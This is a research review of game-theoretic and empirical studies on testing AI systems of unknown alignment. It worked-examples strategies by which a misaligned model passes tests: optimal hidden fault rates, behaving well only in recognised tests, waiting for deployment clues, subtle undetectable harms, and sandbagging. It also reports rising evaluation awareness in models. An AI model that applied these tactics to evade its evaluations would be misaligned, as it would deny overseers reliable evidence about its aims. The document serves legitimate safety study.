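The 80 per cent bar works only if the developer will stick to it. Suppose an AI's record shows that it is misaligned and behaves well 70 per cent of the time. Deploying it would still be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the developer, and refusing would be worth nothing. An AI that expects the developer to deploy it anyway has no reason to behave well 80 per cent of the time. The trustee in the trust game likewise lowered its honesty when the truster could learn the odds but couldn't commit to refusing a bad program.

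Chen and colleagues show that, without commitment, the misaligned AI in this example behaves well exactly half the time in equilibrium, so deploying it is worth zero to the developer. In one such equilibrium, the developer runs two tests. It deploys if both are clean, deploys one time in five if only the second shows misconduct, and otherwise refuses. The developer's expected payoff is 0.5, the same as from perfect screening, and no equilibrium gives it more.

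Screening depends less on commitment. When *G* is 0.1, a developer that has seen misconduct knows that the AI is misaligned and not worth deploying, so it wants to refuse. After ten clean tests, it wants to deploy. The developer would therefore follow this policy without having promised to, and Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests it again gets nearly the payoff of perfect screening.

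They also consider an AI that remembers its earlier runs. If such an AI is misaligned and knows how many tests there will be, it behaves well until they are over. The developer can keep it from knowing by choosing the number at random, say from 0 to 99 with equal probability. Each of the first 100 runs then has a 1 in 100 chance of being the real one. A misaligned AI gains nothing by waiting, since it would risk having to behave well in real use, so it misbehaves at once, and the developer catches it 99 times in 100. But if the number chosen is 0, the developer has to release an AI that it has never tested, knowing that it will misbehave immediately if it is misaligned. That takes a much stronger commitment than refusing an AI that is good enough.

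Chen and colleagues conclude that, without commitment, testing an AI with perfect recall is useless, because in equilibrium the developer does no better than if it had decided on its initial beliefs alone. They argue backwards from the last run that could take place. A misaligned AI that reaches this run knows it has been deployed, so it misbehaves. They say a developer that was too worried to deploy at the start should be just as worried at that point, because a clean record can't lower its estimate of the probability that the AI is misaligned.

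This last step doesn't hold in general. A clean record leaves the estimate unchanged only if misaligned AIs never misbehave in tests, and an AI that is unsure whether a run is real may sometimes misbehave in one. For example, suppose *G* = 1, *R* = 4, the AI is misaligned with probability 1/2, and the developer can run at most one test. The developer deploys at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise tests first, deploying only if the test is clean. A misaligned AI behaves well in its first run with probability 1/3 and misbehaves in any second run.

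- Misbehaving in the first run earns the AI 4/9 × 4 = 16/9. Behaving well there earns it −4/9 + 5/9 × 4, which is also 16/9.
- Deploying at once earns the developer 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1/3 − 2/3) = 1/3. Testing first earns it 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/3, which is also 1/3.

Neither the developer nor the AI can gain by changing its plan, and the developer gets 1/3, compared with 0 without any test. A clean test lowers the chance of misalignment from 1/2 to 1/4. Allowing up to two tests in an equilibrium of the same kind raises the developer's payoff to 3/7. So the claim that testing in this case helps only under imperfect recall looks too strong. Imperfect recall still has a clear practical advantage, because the developer can announce the number of tests and run them all, whereas against an AI with a memory it has to hide the number and sometimes deploy early.

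### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a coding assistant. The company that built the assistant fears it may deliberately write code with security holes, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. The company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, if they reveal no fault, releases it for 10,000 uses.

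A simple safety argument would assume that a misaligned assistant fails each test with a fixed probability, such as 1 per cent. The chance that it passes 1,000 tests is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so passing them all would leave the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000.

An assistant that wants to introduce faults in real use would choose its rate with the tests in mind. Let a fault in real use be worth 1 to it, a use in which it complies be worth *u*, and not being deployed be worth 0. If it can't tell tests from uses, it picks the fault rate *q* that maximises

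(1 − *q*)ᴺ × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*u*].

The number of uses multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the choice. With *s* = 1 − *q*, the expression becomes *s*ᴺ − (1 − *u*)*s*ᴺ⁺¹, which is highest at *s* = *N*/[(*N* + 1)(1 − *u*)] if that value is at most 1.

If the assistant is indifferent between complying and not being deployed, *u* is 0 and its best fault rate is 1/1001. It then passes all 1,000 tests about 37 per cent of the time, and if it passes, it introduces about ten faults in its 10,000 uses. Kovařík and colleagues point out that testing probably catches the misaligned assistant and also limits how many faults it introduces if it isn't caught.

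They don't calculate how likely misalignment is after a clean record. An aligned assistant always passes and a misaligned one passes 37 per cent of the time, so a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment from 50 per cent to 0.37/1.37, or about 27 per cent. Under the fixed-rate assumption, the same record seemed to rule out misalignment.

The same arithmetic for other values of *u* shows how much depends on the assistant's preferences:

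| Value of complying (*u*) | Fault rate | Passes 1,000 tests | Faults if deployed | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 | 0.002% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 | 38% |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 | 50% |

An assistant that dislikes complying even slightly almost never passes the tests. If *u* is above 1/(*N* + 1), an assistant does best to comply every time, in tests and in use. It always passes, so the company learns nothing about its aims but suffers no faults. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result: if a misaligned AI prefers doing the job properly to not being deployed, the developer can get it to behave perfectly, or as close to perfectly as the developer wants, with or without commitment and with or without recall. The value of *u* was 1/3 in the earlier trust game where two simulations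 were enough to keep the trustee honest.

The company probably doesn't know *u*, so it can't tell how much a clean record should reassure it about the assistant's aims. But it can calculate a limit on the average damage. An assistant with a constant fault rate *q* causes an average of 10,000 × *q*(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ faults, counting the cases in which it fails the tests and causes none. This average is highest at *q* = 1/1001, so in this model 1,000 tests limit the average damage from a misaligned assistant to about 3.7 faults, whatever its aims or reasoning ability. Ten times as many tests would cut the limit to about 0.37. Because the limit applies only to the average, a misaligned assistant that passes the tests may cause many more faults.

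### An assistant that knows where it is

This changes if the assistant can always tell a test from a use, perhaps because the company relies on a standard benchmark that the assistant recognises. A misaligned assistant can then comply in all 1,000 tests and introduce a fault in all 10,000 uses, so the chance of misalignment after a clean record is still 50 per cent, and would be even after a million tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the more general point that widening the coverage of adversarial testing may only make bad behaviour depend on whatever distinguishes the tests from deployment, without removing it.

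Engineers have built products that work this way. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues also describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them months later, after a firmware update. People planned the deception in both cases, but it can also arise without planning. In a 2001 experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers tried to remove the fastest copiers by measuring each program's speed in separate tests. Selection led the programs to copy slowly in the tests and quickly everywhere else, although none of them reasoned about the strategy.

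An AI can't fake an ability it lacks, even if it recognises every test. Kovařík and colleagues note that tests therefore still set a lower limit on what it can do. It may be capable of more than the tests show if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

Some assistants fall between these extremes and occasionally pick up clues about whether they are in a test or in deployment. The effect of these clues depends on which of the two they appear in.

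### What the tester can see

The calculations for the coding assistant assume that the company recognises every fault. If the company misses half of them at random, a misaligned assistant with *u* = 0 doubles its fault rate, passes as often as before, and introduces about 20 faults instead of ten, which is worse for the company but not disastrous.

The problem is much more serious if the company can't detect some kind of harm at all. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, *pretending*, which stands for whatever serves a misaligned AI best without any risk of detection, such as introducing a weakness too subtle for the reviewers to find. Pretending is worth less to the AI than an open fault but more than complying, so the AI never complies. Since pretending looks like complying to the company, its value replaces *u* in the formula. If it is worth more than 1/1001 of an open fault, the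 assistant pretends in every test and every use. It passes every test, and the company gets 10,000 small hidden harms. More tests would make open faults less attractive but wouldn't stop the assistant from pretending.

Rejecting the assistant after a single fault also assumes that aligned assistants never make mistakes. An honest assistant that got one task in 1,001 wrong by accident would pass the 1,000 tests as often as the scheming one, about 37 per cent of the time. The company could then learn nothing from a clean record about which kind of assistant it had, and it would reject 63 per cent of honest assistants. It could tolerate a few faults, but a misaligned assistant could then commit about that many without standing out. With enough tests, this becomes the policy Chen and colleagues describe, in which a system has to meet a bar. The company can count on conduct nearly as good as the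 bar requires, but it can't tell an honest system from one that is only as good as it has to be. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether a deliberate fault does more harm than an accidental one, which it usually would, since the assistant can choose which task to get wrong.

The example also assumes that the company does nothing after releasing the assistant. In reality the company would keep monitoring it and might withdraw it after its first fault in use. With this withdrawal rule and the same assumptions, including *u* = 0, the best fault rate for the assistant falls to about 1 in 4,200. It passes the tests 79 per cent of the time and, once deployed, has a 91 per cent chance of committing its one fault. The average damage from a misaligned assistant falls from 3.7 faults to about 0.7, although the tests catch it less often. Withdrawal helps only if the company notices the fault and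 a single fault is not catastrophic.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, builds a general theory of such continuing relationships. He separates verification, which limits what an AI can credibly claim about itself, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what the AI is like and what it does. Monitoring gives the AI a reason to behave well now because its future permissions depend on the evidence. This works even if the AI knows its actions are real, provided it values those permissions more than what it could gain by misbehaving today.

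In the model of Chen and colleagues, a developer whose AI fails the test is left with nothing. In practice, a developer that rejects one AI usually trains another. If an AI expects its successor to have similar aims, it loses less by failing, and Chen and colleagues note that it may then be less disciplined. Successive models trained in much the same way could plausibly have similar aims, so the figures above may overstate how careful a misaligned AI would be.

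Chen and colleagues suggest that the scheme suits tasks that meet three conditions: the developer can simulate the task convincingly, the developer can judge the result, and nothing is at stake unless the AI has been deployed. They note that a proof of an important mathematical conjecture is easy to check, but finding one fails the last condition because the proof is worth as much if the AI finds it in a test. Long projects in business or government may fail the other two, because a developer can't easily simulate two years of running a company or tell at the end whether the decisions were good. Chen and colleagues suspect that more valuable tasks may be harder to simulate and evaluate.

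Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about a model as results about the world. In the perfect-test example, enough tests can make the harm from a misaligned AI as small as one likes. This no longer holds if the AI can do harm that nobody detects or can sometimes be sure that it is in deployment.

### Other ways to delegate to an AI of unknown alignment

Economists have long studied how to delegate decisions to an expert whose interests differ from one's own. In the standard models, the employer knows which way the expert is biased and limits the expert's choices. An AI's biases are uncertain, however, and several recent papers explore ways to delegate that don't depend on hiding from the AI whether a situation is real.

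Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider a developer that commits to a published rule linking an AI's test scores to its permissions. They assume that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one. In their main example, the right action on a task is a number between 0 and 1, such as an amount to spend, with every amount equally likely. The AI sees the right amount but wants to exceed it by *b*, its bias. It can spend at most *c*, its capability. The developer's loss is the square of the error, and it can control the AI only by setting a spending limit.

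If the developer knew the bias, it would set the limit at 1 − *b*. The AI would then hit the limit whenever the right amount was above 1 − 2*b*, and those amounts average 1 − *b*. An AI that can't reach this limit is limited by its own capability instead.

Now suppose that more capable AIs are more biased, with *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1. An AI of capability 0.75 has a bias of 0.2 and should have a limit of 0.75, while one of capability 1 has a bias of 0.3 and should have a limit of 0.7. The stronger AI can get the looser limit by deliberately scoring 0.75. To remove this incentive, the developer must never lower the limit as the score rises. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, whenever bias rises with capability, the best such rule does no better than a single limit for everyone, so the developer gains nothing from the evaluation.

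If more capable AIs are less biased, there is no conflict. With *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*, an AI of capability 0.75 again gets a limit of 0.75, and one of capability 1 gets 0.9. The stronger AI has no reason to hide its strength and the weaker one can't imitate it, so the developer does as well as if it knew both capability and bias from the start.

These tests work even when the AI knows it is being tested, so they are much easier to run than those of Chen and colleagues. They measure capability, and a weak AI can't fake a high score. A test of conduct has to leave the AI unsure whether its conduct counts, because a misaligned AI can easily fake good conduct. The drawback of measuring capability is that it has to stand in for alignment. Nobody knows whether more capable systems will be more or less biased, and the value of the evaluation depends entirely on that.

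Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, limit the damage by controlling what the AI sees. In their example, a doctor knows that a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and not treating is worth 0. With no further information, the doctor treats nobody. The doctor then shows an AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

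At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI says so, and the doctor gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the same patients need treatment, but a misaligned AI claims that nobody in the smaller group does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, which matches the known total, so the doctor can't detect the lie. The doctor then treats the whole of the larger group and loses 0.6 per patient. A doctor who weighed only these two extremes would consult the AI if the chance of the best case was above 60 per cent.

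The doctor can reduce the stakes by choosing a rarer attribute. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out 1 per cent of all patients, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1 per cent to be mistreated, but an aligned AI can do little good either. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of the patients in a group need treatment, the doctor's best options fall on a straight line between trusting the AI fully and ignoring it, with gains and risks rising together at a constant rate. In more evenly divided groups, a misaligned AI has more ways to lie, and the line bends at an intermediate "hedge point", which can be better than either extreme.

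The developer in Chen and colleagues' paper tries to find out what the AI is like, whereas the doctor in Fudenberg and Liang's never does. Fudenberg and Liang call the two approaches complementary. Their own approach needs no realistic test and no assumption about the AI's memory, but it applies to an adviser whose claims someone can partly check against known totals. It would be of little help with a coding assistant that acts on its own.

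We can also frame the choice as how much misalignment a user can accept. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) weighs an AI's alignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the range of things it can do that the user can't. An imperfectly aligned AI may be worth using if it is accurate enough and gives the user good enough new options. In Chen and colleagues' model, a developer for whom *G* is 1 faces a simple version of this choice and accepts any AI that behaves well more than half the time.

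## When clues reveal what is real

Simulation and testing have worked so far because the agent can't tell whether its move is real. Kovarik and colleagues separate two versions of the objection that no simulation can be good enough to keep the agent unsure. The first is that a perfect imitation is impossible in principle, because a simulated mind lacks something that a real one has. The second is that a perfect imitation is possible in principle but too difficult in practice.

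### Could an agent always know that it is real?

The objection in principle is usually that simulated consciousness is not real consciousness, so a person who knows that she is conscious can conclude that she is not simulated. Functionalists reply that a mind depends only on how its parts work together, so a faithful simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious too. John Searle argued against functionalism with his Chinese Room, in which a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols gives fluent answers without understanding Chinese.

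Kovarik and colleagues take no side in the dispute about people, because they think AI agents are different. A computer model of a brain is a different kind of object from a brain, but a copy of a program is the same kind of object as the original. Both run the same code on the same kind of hardware, perhaps on the same machine, and differ only in where their input bits come from. So if the original is conscious, it is hard to see why the copy would not be.

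Even a difference in experience wouldn't help the agent, because two runs of the same program on the same input, including any random numbers, produce the same output. The objection also doesn't cover simpler programs. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a programmer could write reasoning about self-location into a simple rule-based agent, which would then have good reason to doubt whether its inputs were real.

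### Sealed programs and open ones

The practical objection is more serious. Kovarik and colleagues respond by asking whether some agent is advanced enough to do a given task but still simple enough to be placed in a simulation of that task that it cannot distinguish from the real one.

The donation programs that Alice and Bob send to Cecile can be simulated without being able to tell. It is much less clear whether this is possible for programs with direct access to their owners' bank accounts. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that the task gets sharply harder the more an agent interacts with the world. They expect the amount of interaction, together with how actively the agent tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, to predict the difficulty better than the agent's complexity does. For example, a sophisticated program that sees only one number may be easier to simulate than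 a crude one with access to the internet.

A designer can also make reality more like the simulation. In their paper on testing, Kovařík and colleagues mention limiting an AI's inputs in deployment to the kinds it receives in tests. For example, the owner's software could give a payment program only a balance and a proposed payment, then carry out the program's decision. Such a program would be nearly as easy to simulate as Cecile's, but less useful than an assistant that could look into the account and decide what needed paying.

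The players in a recursive joint simulation have a reason to accept such limits. If both can tell when they are real, both defect and get 1, whereas if neither can tell, both can get 3. But Row would do best if it alone could tell, because it could cooperate in every simulation and then defect in real play for a payoff of 5. Column therefore needs assurance that Row can't tell. Kovarik and colleagues suggest designing agents and protocols that let an agent prove it won't be able to distinguish simulation from real play.

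### How strong a clue cooperation can survive

The model of recursive joint simulation allows no clues. Kovarik and colleagues don't calculate what a clue would do, but we can work it out from their example with a simulation probability of 0.99. In that example, an agent about to move has a 1% chance of being real. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger sustains cooperation as long as that chance is at most 50%.

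A clue's strength is how many times likelier the agent is to see it in real play than in a simulation. Seeing the clue multiplies the agent's odds of being real by that number, so a rare clue can have a strength of up to 99 before the agent defects. Suppose the agent sees a clue in one real game in 1,000 and in one simulation in 50,000. The clue's strength is 50, so it raises the agent's credence in being real from 1 per cent to 50/149, or about 34 per cent, and the agent still cooperates. If the clue appeared in only one simulation in 200,000, its strength would be 200, the credence would rise to 67 per cent, and the agent would defect.

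With these payoffs, the limit is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is also the average number of simulations. At *p* = 0.8, it is 4. A greater temptation to defect also lowers the limit. If exploiting a cooperator paid 9 instead of 5, defecting would raise the payoff by 6 in real play and still lower a copy's payoff by 2, so at *p* = 0.99 the limit would be 33.

This calculation assumes that the clue is too rare to affect how the other player behaves. Consider instead a conclusive clue that occurs only in real play and reaches each real agent independently with probability ε. An agent that sees it defects, whatever the value of *p*. But no copy ever sees it, so the screen still shows unbroken cooperation, and agents without the clue still do best to cooperate. The average real payoff is

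3(1 − ε)² + 5ε(1 − ε) + ε² = 3 − ε − ε².

The first term covers the case where neither agent sees the clue, the second covers the case where only this agent sees it, and the third covers the case where both see it. The payoff is 2.99 when ε is 1 per cent, 2.89 when it is 10 per cent, 2.25 when it is 50 per cent and 1.29 when it is 90 per cent. Cooperation declines gradually as ε rises, although the record on the screen looks equally good at every value of ε.

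Clues that sometimes mislead copies damage cooperation in a different way. Suppose a clue reaches each real agent half the time and each copy once in 1,000 simulations. Its strength is 500, so any agent that sees it defects, including a copy that mistakenly believes it is real. Under grim trigger, that defection leads to defection at every level above it, including the real game. With 99 simulations on average, the real agents would find a defection on the record about one time in six, and both would defect.

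Frequent clues also make weaker clues more dangerous. As real cooperation becomes less common, a copy has less to lose by defecting. If continued cooperation were worth 2 instead of 3, and defecting in real play still gained 2, the limit would fall from 99 to about 50. A more forgiving strategy than grim trigger would lose less to false alarms but would also deter defection less.

Clues that expose a simulation do much less harm. A copy that knows it is simulated still cooperates, because defecting would gain it nothing and would get the original punished. These clues do affect agents that see none, because seeing no clue is now more likely in real play than in a simulation. If half of all simulations contain a clue, seeing none counts as a clue of strength 2 in favour of reality. That strength reaches the limit of 99 only when about 99 per cent of simulations contain a clue. Below that,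 the real agents can still cooperate every time and get 3 each.

### When more tests detect nothing more

The difference between clues to reality and clues to simulation also matters when a developer tests an AI. Chen and colleagues study a version of their evaluation game in which the AI sometimes learns for certain whether it is in a test or deployed. This happens with probability *t* in each test and probability *d* in deployment. Otherwise the AI learns nothing about where it is, and it never remembers earlier runs.

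Suppose again that the developer deploys the AI only after *N* clean tests, and that a deployed misaligned AI gains *R* by misbehaving and loses 1 by behaving well. It behaves well whenever it knows it is in a test, and misbehaves whenever it knows it is deployed. It has to decide only how often to behave well when it sees nothing. If it does so with probability *s*, its expected payoff is

[*t* + (1 − *t*)*s*]ᴺ × [*R* − (1 − *d*)*s*(*R* + 1)].

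The next table shows how often a misaligned AI with *R* = 4 passes every test if it chooses the best *s*.

| Tests | No clues | Deployment reveals itself 30% of the time | Tests reveal themselves 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 57% | 90% |
| 5 | 13% | 78% | 59% |
| 10 | 4% | 100% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 100% | 25% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 100% | 5% |

In the middle column, the AI can wait for a clue that it has been deployed, because it knows that deployment will often come with one. It behaves well when it sees no clue and misbehaves when it is certain that it is deployed. Each added test makes the AI less likely to be caught, up to seven tests. With seven or more, it behaves well in every test, so testing detects nothing. The developer still gets some benefit, because a deployed AI behaves well the 70 per cent of the time that it sees no clue, but the clean test record gives no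 information about the AI's aims.

In the last column, the AI can't expect a clear sign that it is deployed. At best, it sees no sign that it is in a test. With 11 tests or fewer, it misbehaves whenever it sees no such sign, so each test has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it. With more tests, it becomes more careful, but the tests still catch it more often. Kovařík and colleagues compare holding out for a clear sign of deployment to waiting for a green flag, and acting when there is no sign of a test to settling for a yellow one.

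Chen and colleagues show that a long series of tests is sure to expose the misaligned AI only if *d* is below 1/(*R* + 1). This limit is 20 per cent when *R* = 4, and it falls as misconduct becomes more valuable to the AI. If a single act of misconduct is worth 99 times what the AI loses by doing the job properly, then even with a 1 per cent chance of recognising deployment, testing is no longer sure to expose it. Such an AI would misbehave only rarely, but a single act of misconduct might be a catastrophe.

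The coding assistant with 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses is even more sensitive to clues. Suppose the assistant is indifferent between complying and not being deployed, and that it can never recognise a test as a test. Without clues, it passed all the tests 37 per cent of the time. If it can recognise at least one use in 1,001 as real, it does best to comply whenever it is unsure, so it always passes. If it can recognise 1 per cent of uses as real, it introduces about 100 faults. The earlier limit of 3.7 on the average number of faults no longer holds, and more tests would not restore it. An assistant that prefers complying to not being deployed would have complied every time without clues, but it now also introduces about 100 faults.

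The effect of a clue depends largely on whether it is conclusive. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer that insists on a clean record can still screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly if every observation also occurs in tests with at least some fixed probability, however small. A misaligned AI can't behave well after every kind of observation, because deployment would then be worth less than nothing to it. So it must sometimes misbehave after at least one kind, and in a long enough series of tests that observation will occur often enough to expose it.

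The number of tests needed can be very large. If *R* = 4 and the AI makes a particular observation in 90 per cent of deployments and one test in ten, a misaligned AI passes 100 tests about 4 per cent of the time. If the observation occurs in only one test in 100, the developer needs about 1,000 tests to reach the same pass rate.

Better clues to deployment can even help a developer, if a misaligned AI that usually behaves well is worth having. Such clues make deployment more valuable to the AI, so it takes more care to get there. The effect is small in this example. If the developer values good behaviour as much as it fears bad behaviour, and the clue appears in one test in ten, raising the clue's frequency in deployment from 80 to 90 per cent increases the value of testing a misaligned AI 100 times from about 0.013 to 0.017.

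An observation that is equally likely in a test and in deployment does not change the odds that the AI is in deployment, however strongly it makes the AI suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If deployment contains the same tasks, suspicion caused by the task will probably arise there about as often, and the AI will behave there as it did in the tests, so the test results remain a reasonable guide to deployment.

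### Realism against recognition

More capable AI could help developers build realistic tests, but it could also recognise them more easily. Kovařík and colleagues call this an "offence-defence balance" and say that building informative tests might become easy, prohibitively difficult or something in between. They mention a similar contest in computer security, where virus writers design viruses to avoid decoy machines and antivirus companies respond by making the decoys more convincing.

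Several recent papers measure how realistic automated audits are. In these audits, one AI model plays the user and simulates the environment for the model under test. A judge compares a record of the audit with one from real use and picks the more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit. If the judge couldn't tell the records apart, the rate would be about 50 per cent.

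Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditing model materials from real deployments. This raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent in audits testing whether a coding model would cheat to get a good score. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits do not seem to have been misleading in this case.

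Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spent extra computing power on making each step of an audit more realistic, and used the model under test as the judge. In one experiment with three Anthropic models, the audits became much easier to identify as the models became stronger:

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | With extra computing |
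|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |

The weakest model mistook the ordinary audits for real use more than half the time. The strongest almost never did, and it still identified the improved audits as audits about nine times in ten. In another experiment, extra computing raised the win rate from 2 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1 to 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. More computing kept improving realism for all four models, but the audits also drifted from what they were supposed to test. GPT-5.5's score for keeping to the original purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

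These results suggest that models can recognise tests, at least when testers build the whole scenario themselves. But they measure whether a model can identify a test when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues think the measured rate is probably close to an upper limit on how often models are aware of being tested, since a model may not consider the question unprompted.

Tests seem to be more realistic when they start from real sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an AI auditor continue records of real coding sessions. When an AI judge compared sessions for realism against the same set of other real sessions, the continued sessions won 42 per cent of the time, the original sessions 43 per cent, and audits built from scratch 29 per cent. The comparison used 90 audits based on only ten sessions, with at most three further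 exchanges in each, so it doesn't show that realism would last through a long task. A more perceptive model might also notice differences that the judge missed.

A low win rate suggests that tests are often recognisable. In Chen and colleagues' model, a developer can partly make up for this with more tests, as long as some of them are not recognisable. It is more damaging if deployment sometimes contains a clue that appears in no test, which is possible even with a win rate of 50 per cent. With 1,000 tests, the coding assistant would need such a clue in only one use in 1,001. Audits that begin from real records may reduce this risk because they contain material from deployment, but they can include only the kinds of situation that someone has already recorded.

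Kovařík and colleagues discuss two confident predictions about AI testing. Optimists expect that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from reality, or to detect scheming by examining a system's internals. Pessimists expect testing to fail against a superintelligent AI and worry that work on better tests will create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues regard the first view as speculation about how future methods will perform on future systems, and find the evidence for the second far from conclusive. The audits of 2026 give the pessimists some support, since the strongest models identified nearly all the artificial tests. But the audits don't settle the question for narrower systems, whose developers can choose what the system sees.

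## How AI systems behave when they suspect a test

The realism win rate measures how well a model can identify a test when asked. The theory depends on whether a model considers, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and whether this changes how it acts. *Evaluation awareness* is the usual name for a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is in a test. Researchers look for it in what the model writes, in its internal activity and in its behavior, and these often give conflicting evidence.

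### What a model writes, represents and does

Most current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can search it for remarks about testing. OpenAI's o3, for example, occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment". Such a remark shows that the idea came up, but not that it influenced the answer. The absence of a remark is also hard to interpret, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

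Asking a model whether it is being tested can make it suspect that it is. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI agents would cover up fraud and violent crime on instruction, then repeated the test with an added sentence asking the model whether it was in an evaluation or in deployment. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently answered that it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 did so 70% of the time. But the transcripts showed models treating the added sentence itself as a sign of an evaluation, so their answers can't show what they would have believed without it.

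A model's spontaneous remarks about being tested can be ambiguous. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied chains of thought from o3's training. The model sometimes used "evaluation" and "training environment" interchangeably. It also mentioned "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and seemed to use it for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya often found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. They also measured *metagaming*, a broader category than test awareness that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario's story.

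A model's internal activity can reveal suspicion of a test that doesn't appear in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in six models whose parameters anyone can download. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model picked out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, a probe may be detecting differences in topic or style between the two sets of prompts rather than suspicion. Researchers get stronger evidence by suppressing the internal signal and checking whether the model acts differently.

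Models that suspect a test seem to leave it out of their output more often than they mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. In 6.5 per cent of the model's turns, its activations suggested it was aware of being tested but its output didn't. Its output showed this awareness in 1.1 per cent of turns, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous.

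### How often models suspect a test

The best-known figure comes from a study that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published with OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers gave alignment tests to successive versions of o3 from a period when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The tests weren't part of this training. The share of runs in which the model recognised an alignment test in its chain of thought rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In tests of ability the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't simply begun to call everything an alignment test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that longer reasoning doesn't explain the broader rise in metagaming, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. They have seen similar increases in more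 recent training runs.

Models differ a lot in how often they mention that they might be in a test. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and in 26.5 per cent when it didn't. The figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 17.1 and 12.7 per cent. Yet this version was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the tests when the researchers asked it to, so its lower rate doesn't mean that it was worse at recognising tests.

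The institute also took ordinary coding jobs from its own records and recreated them in its test environment. When models had to tell these tests from real use, the most accurate was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than guessing. They distinguished the sabotage tests from real use more easily, so they seem to have recognised those tests more by the unusual task than by the artificial environment. The institute thinks unusual tasks may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do.

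Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. Recent cards mostly suggest that models' awareness of being tested is rising. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models and found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

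The most detailed series comes from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript. A judge model then flagged those in which the audited model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It flagged 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The earlier figure for Mythos Preview, about 29 per cent, isn't comparable because it counts any transcript in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, even if this didn't affect its choices.

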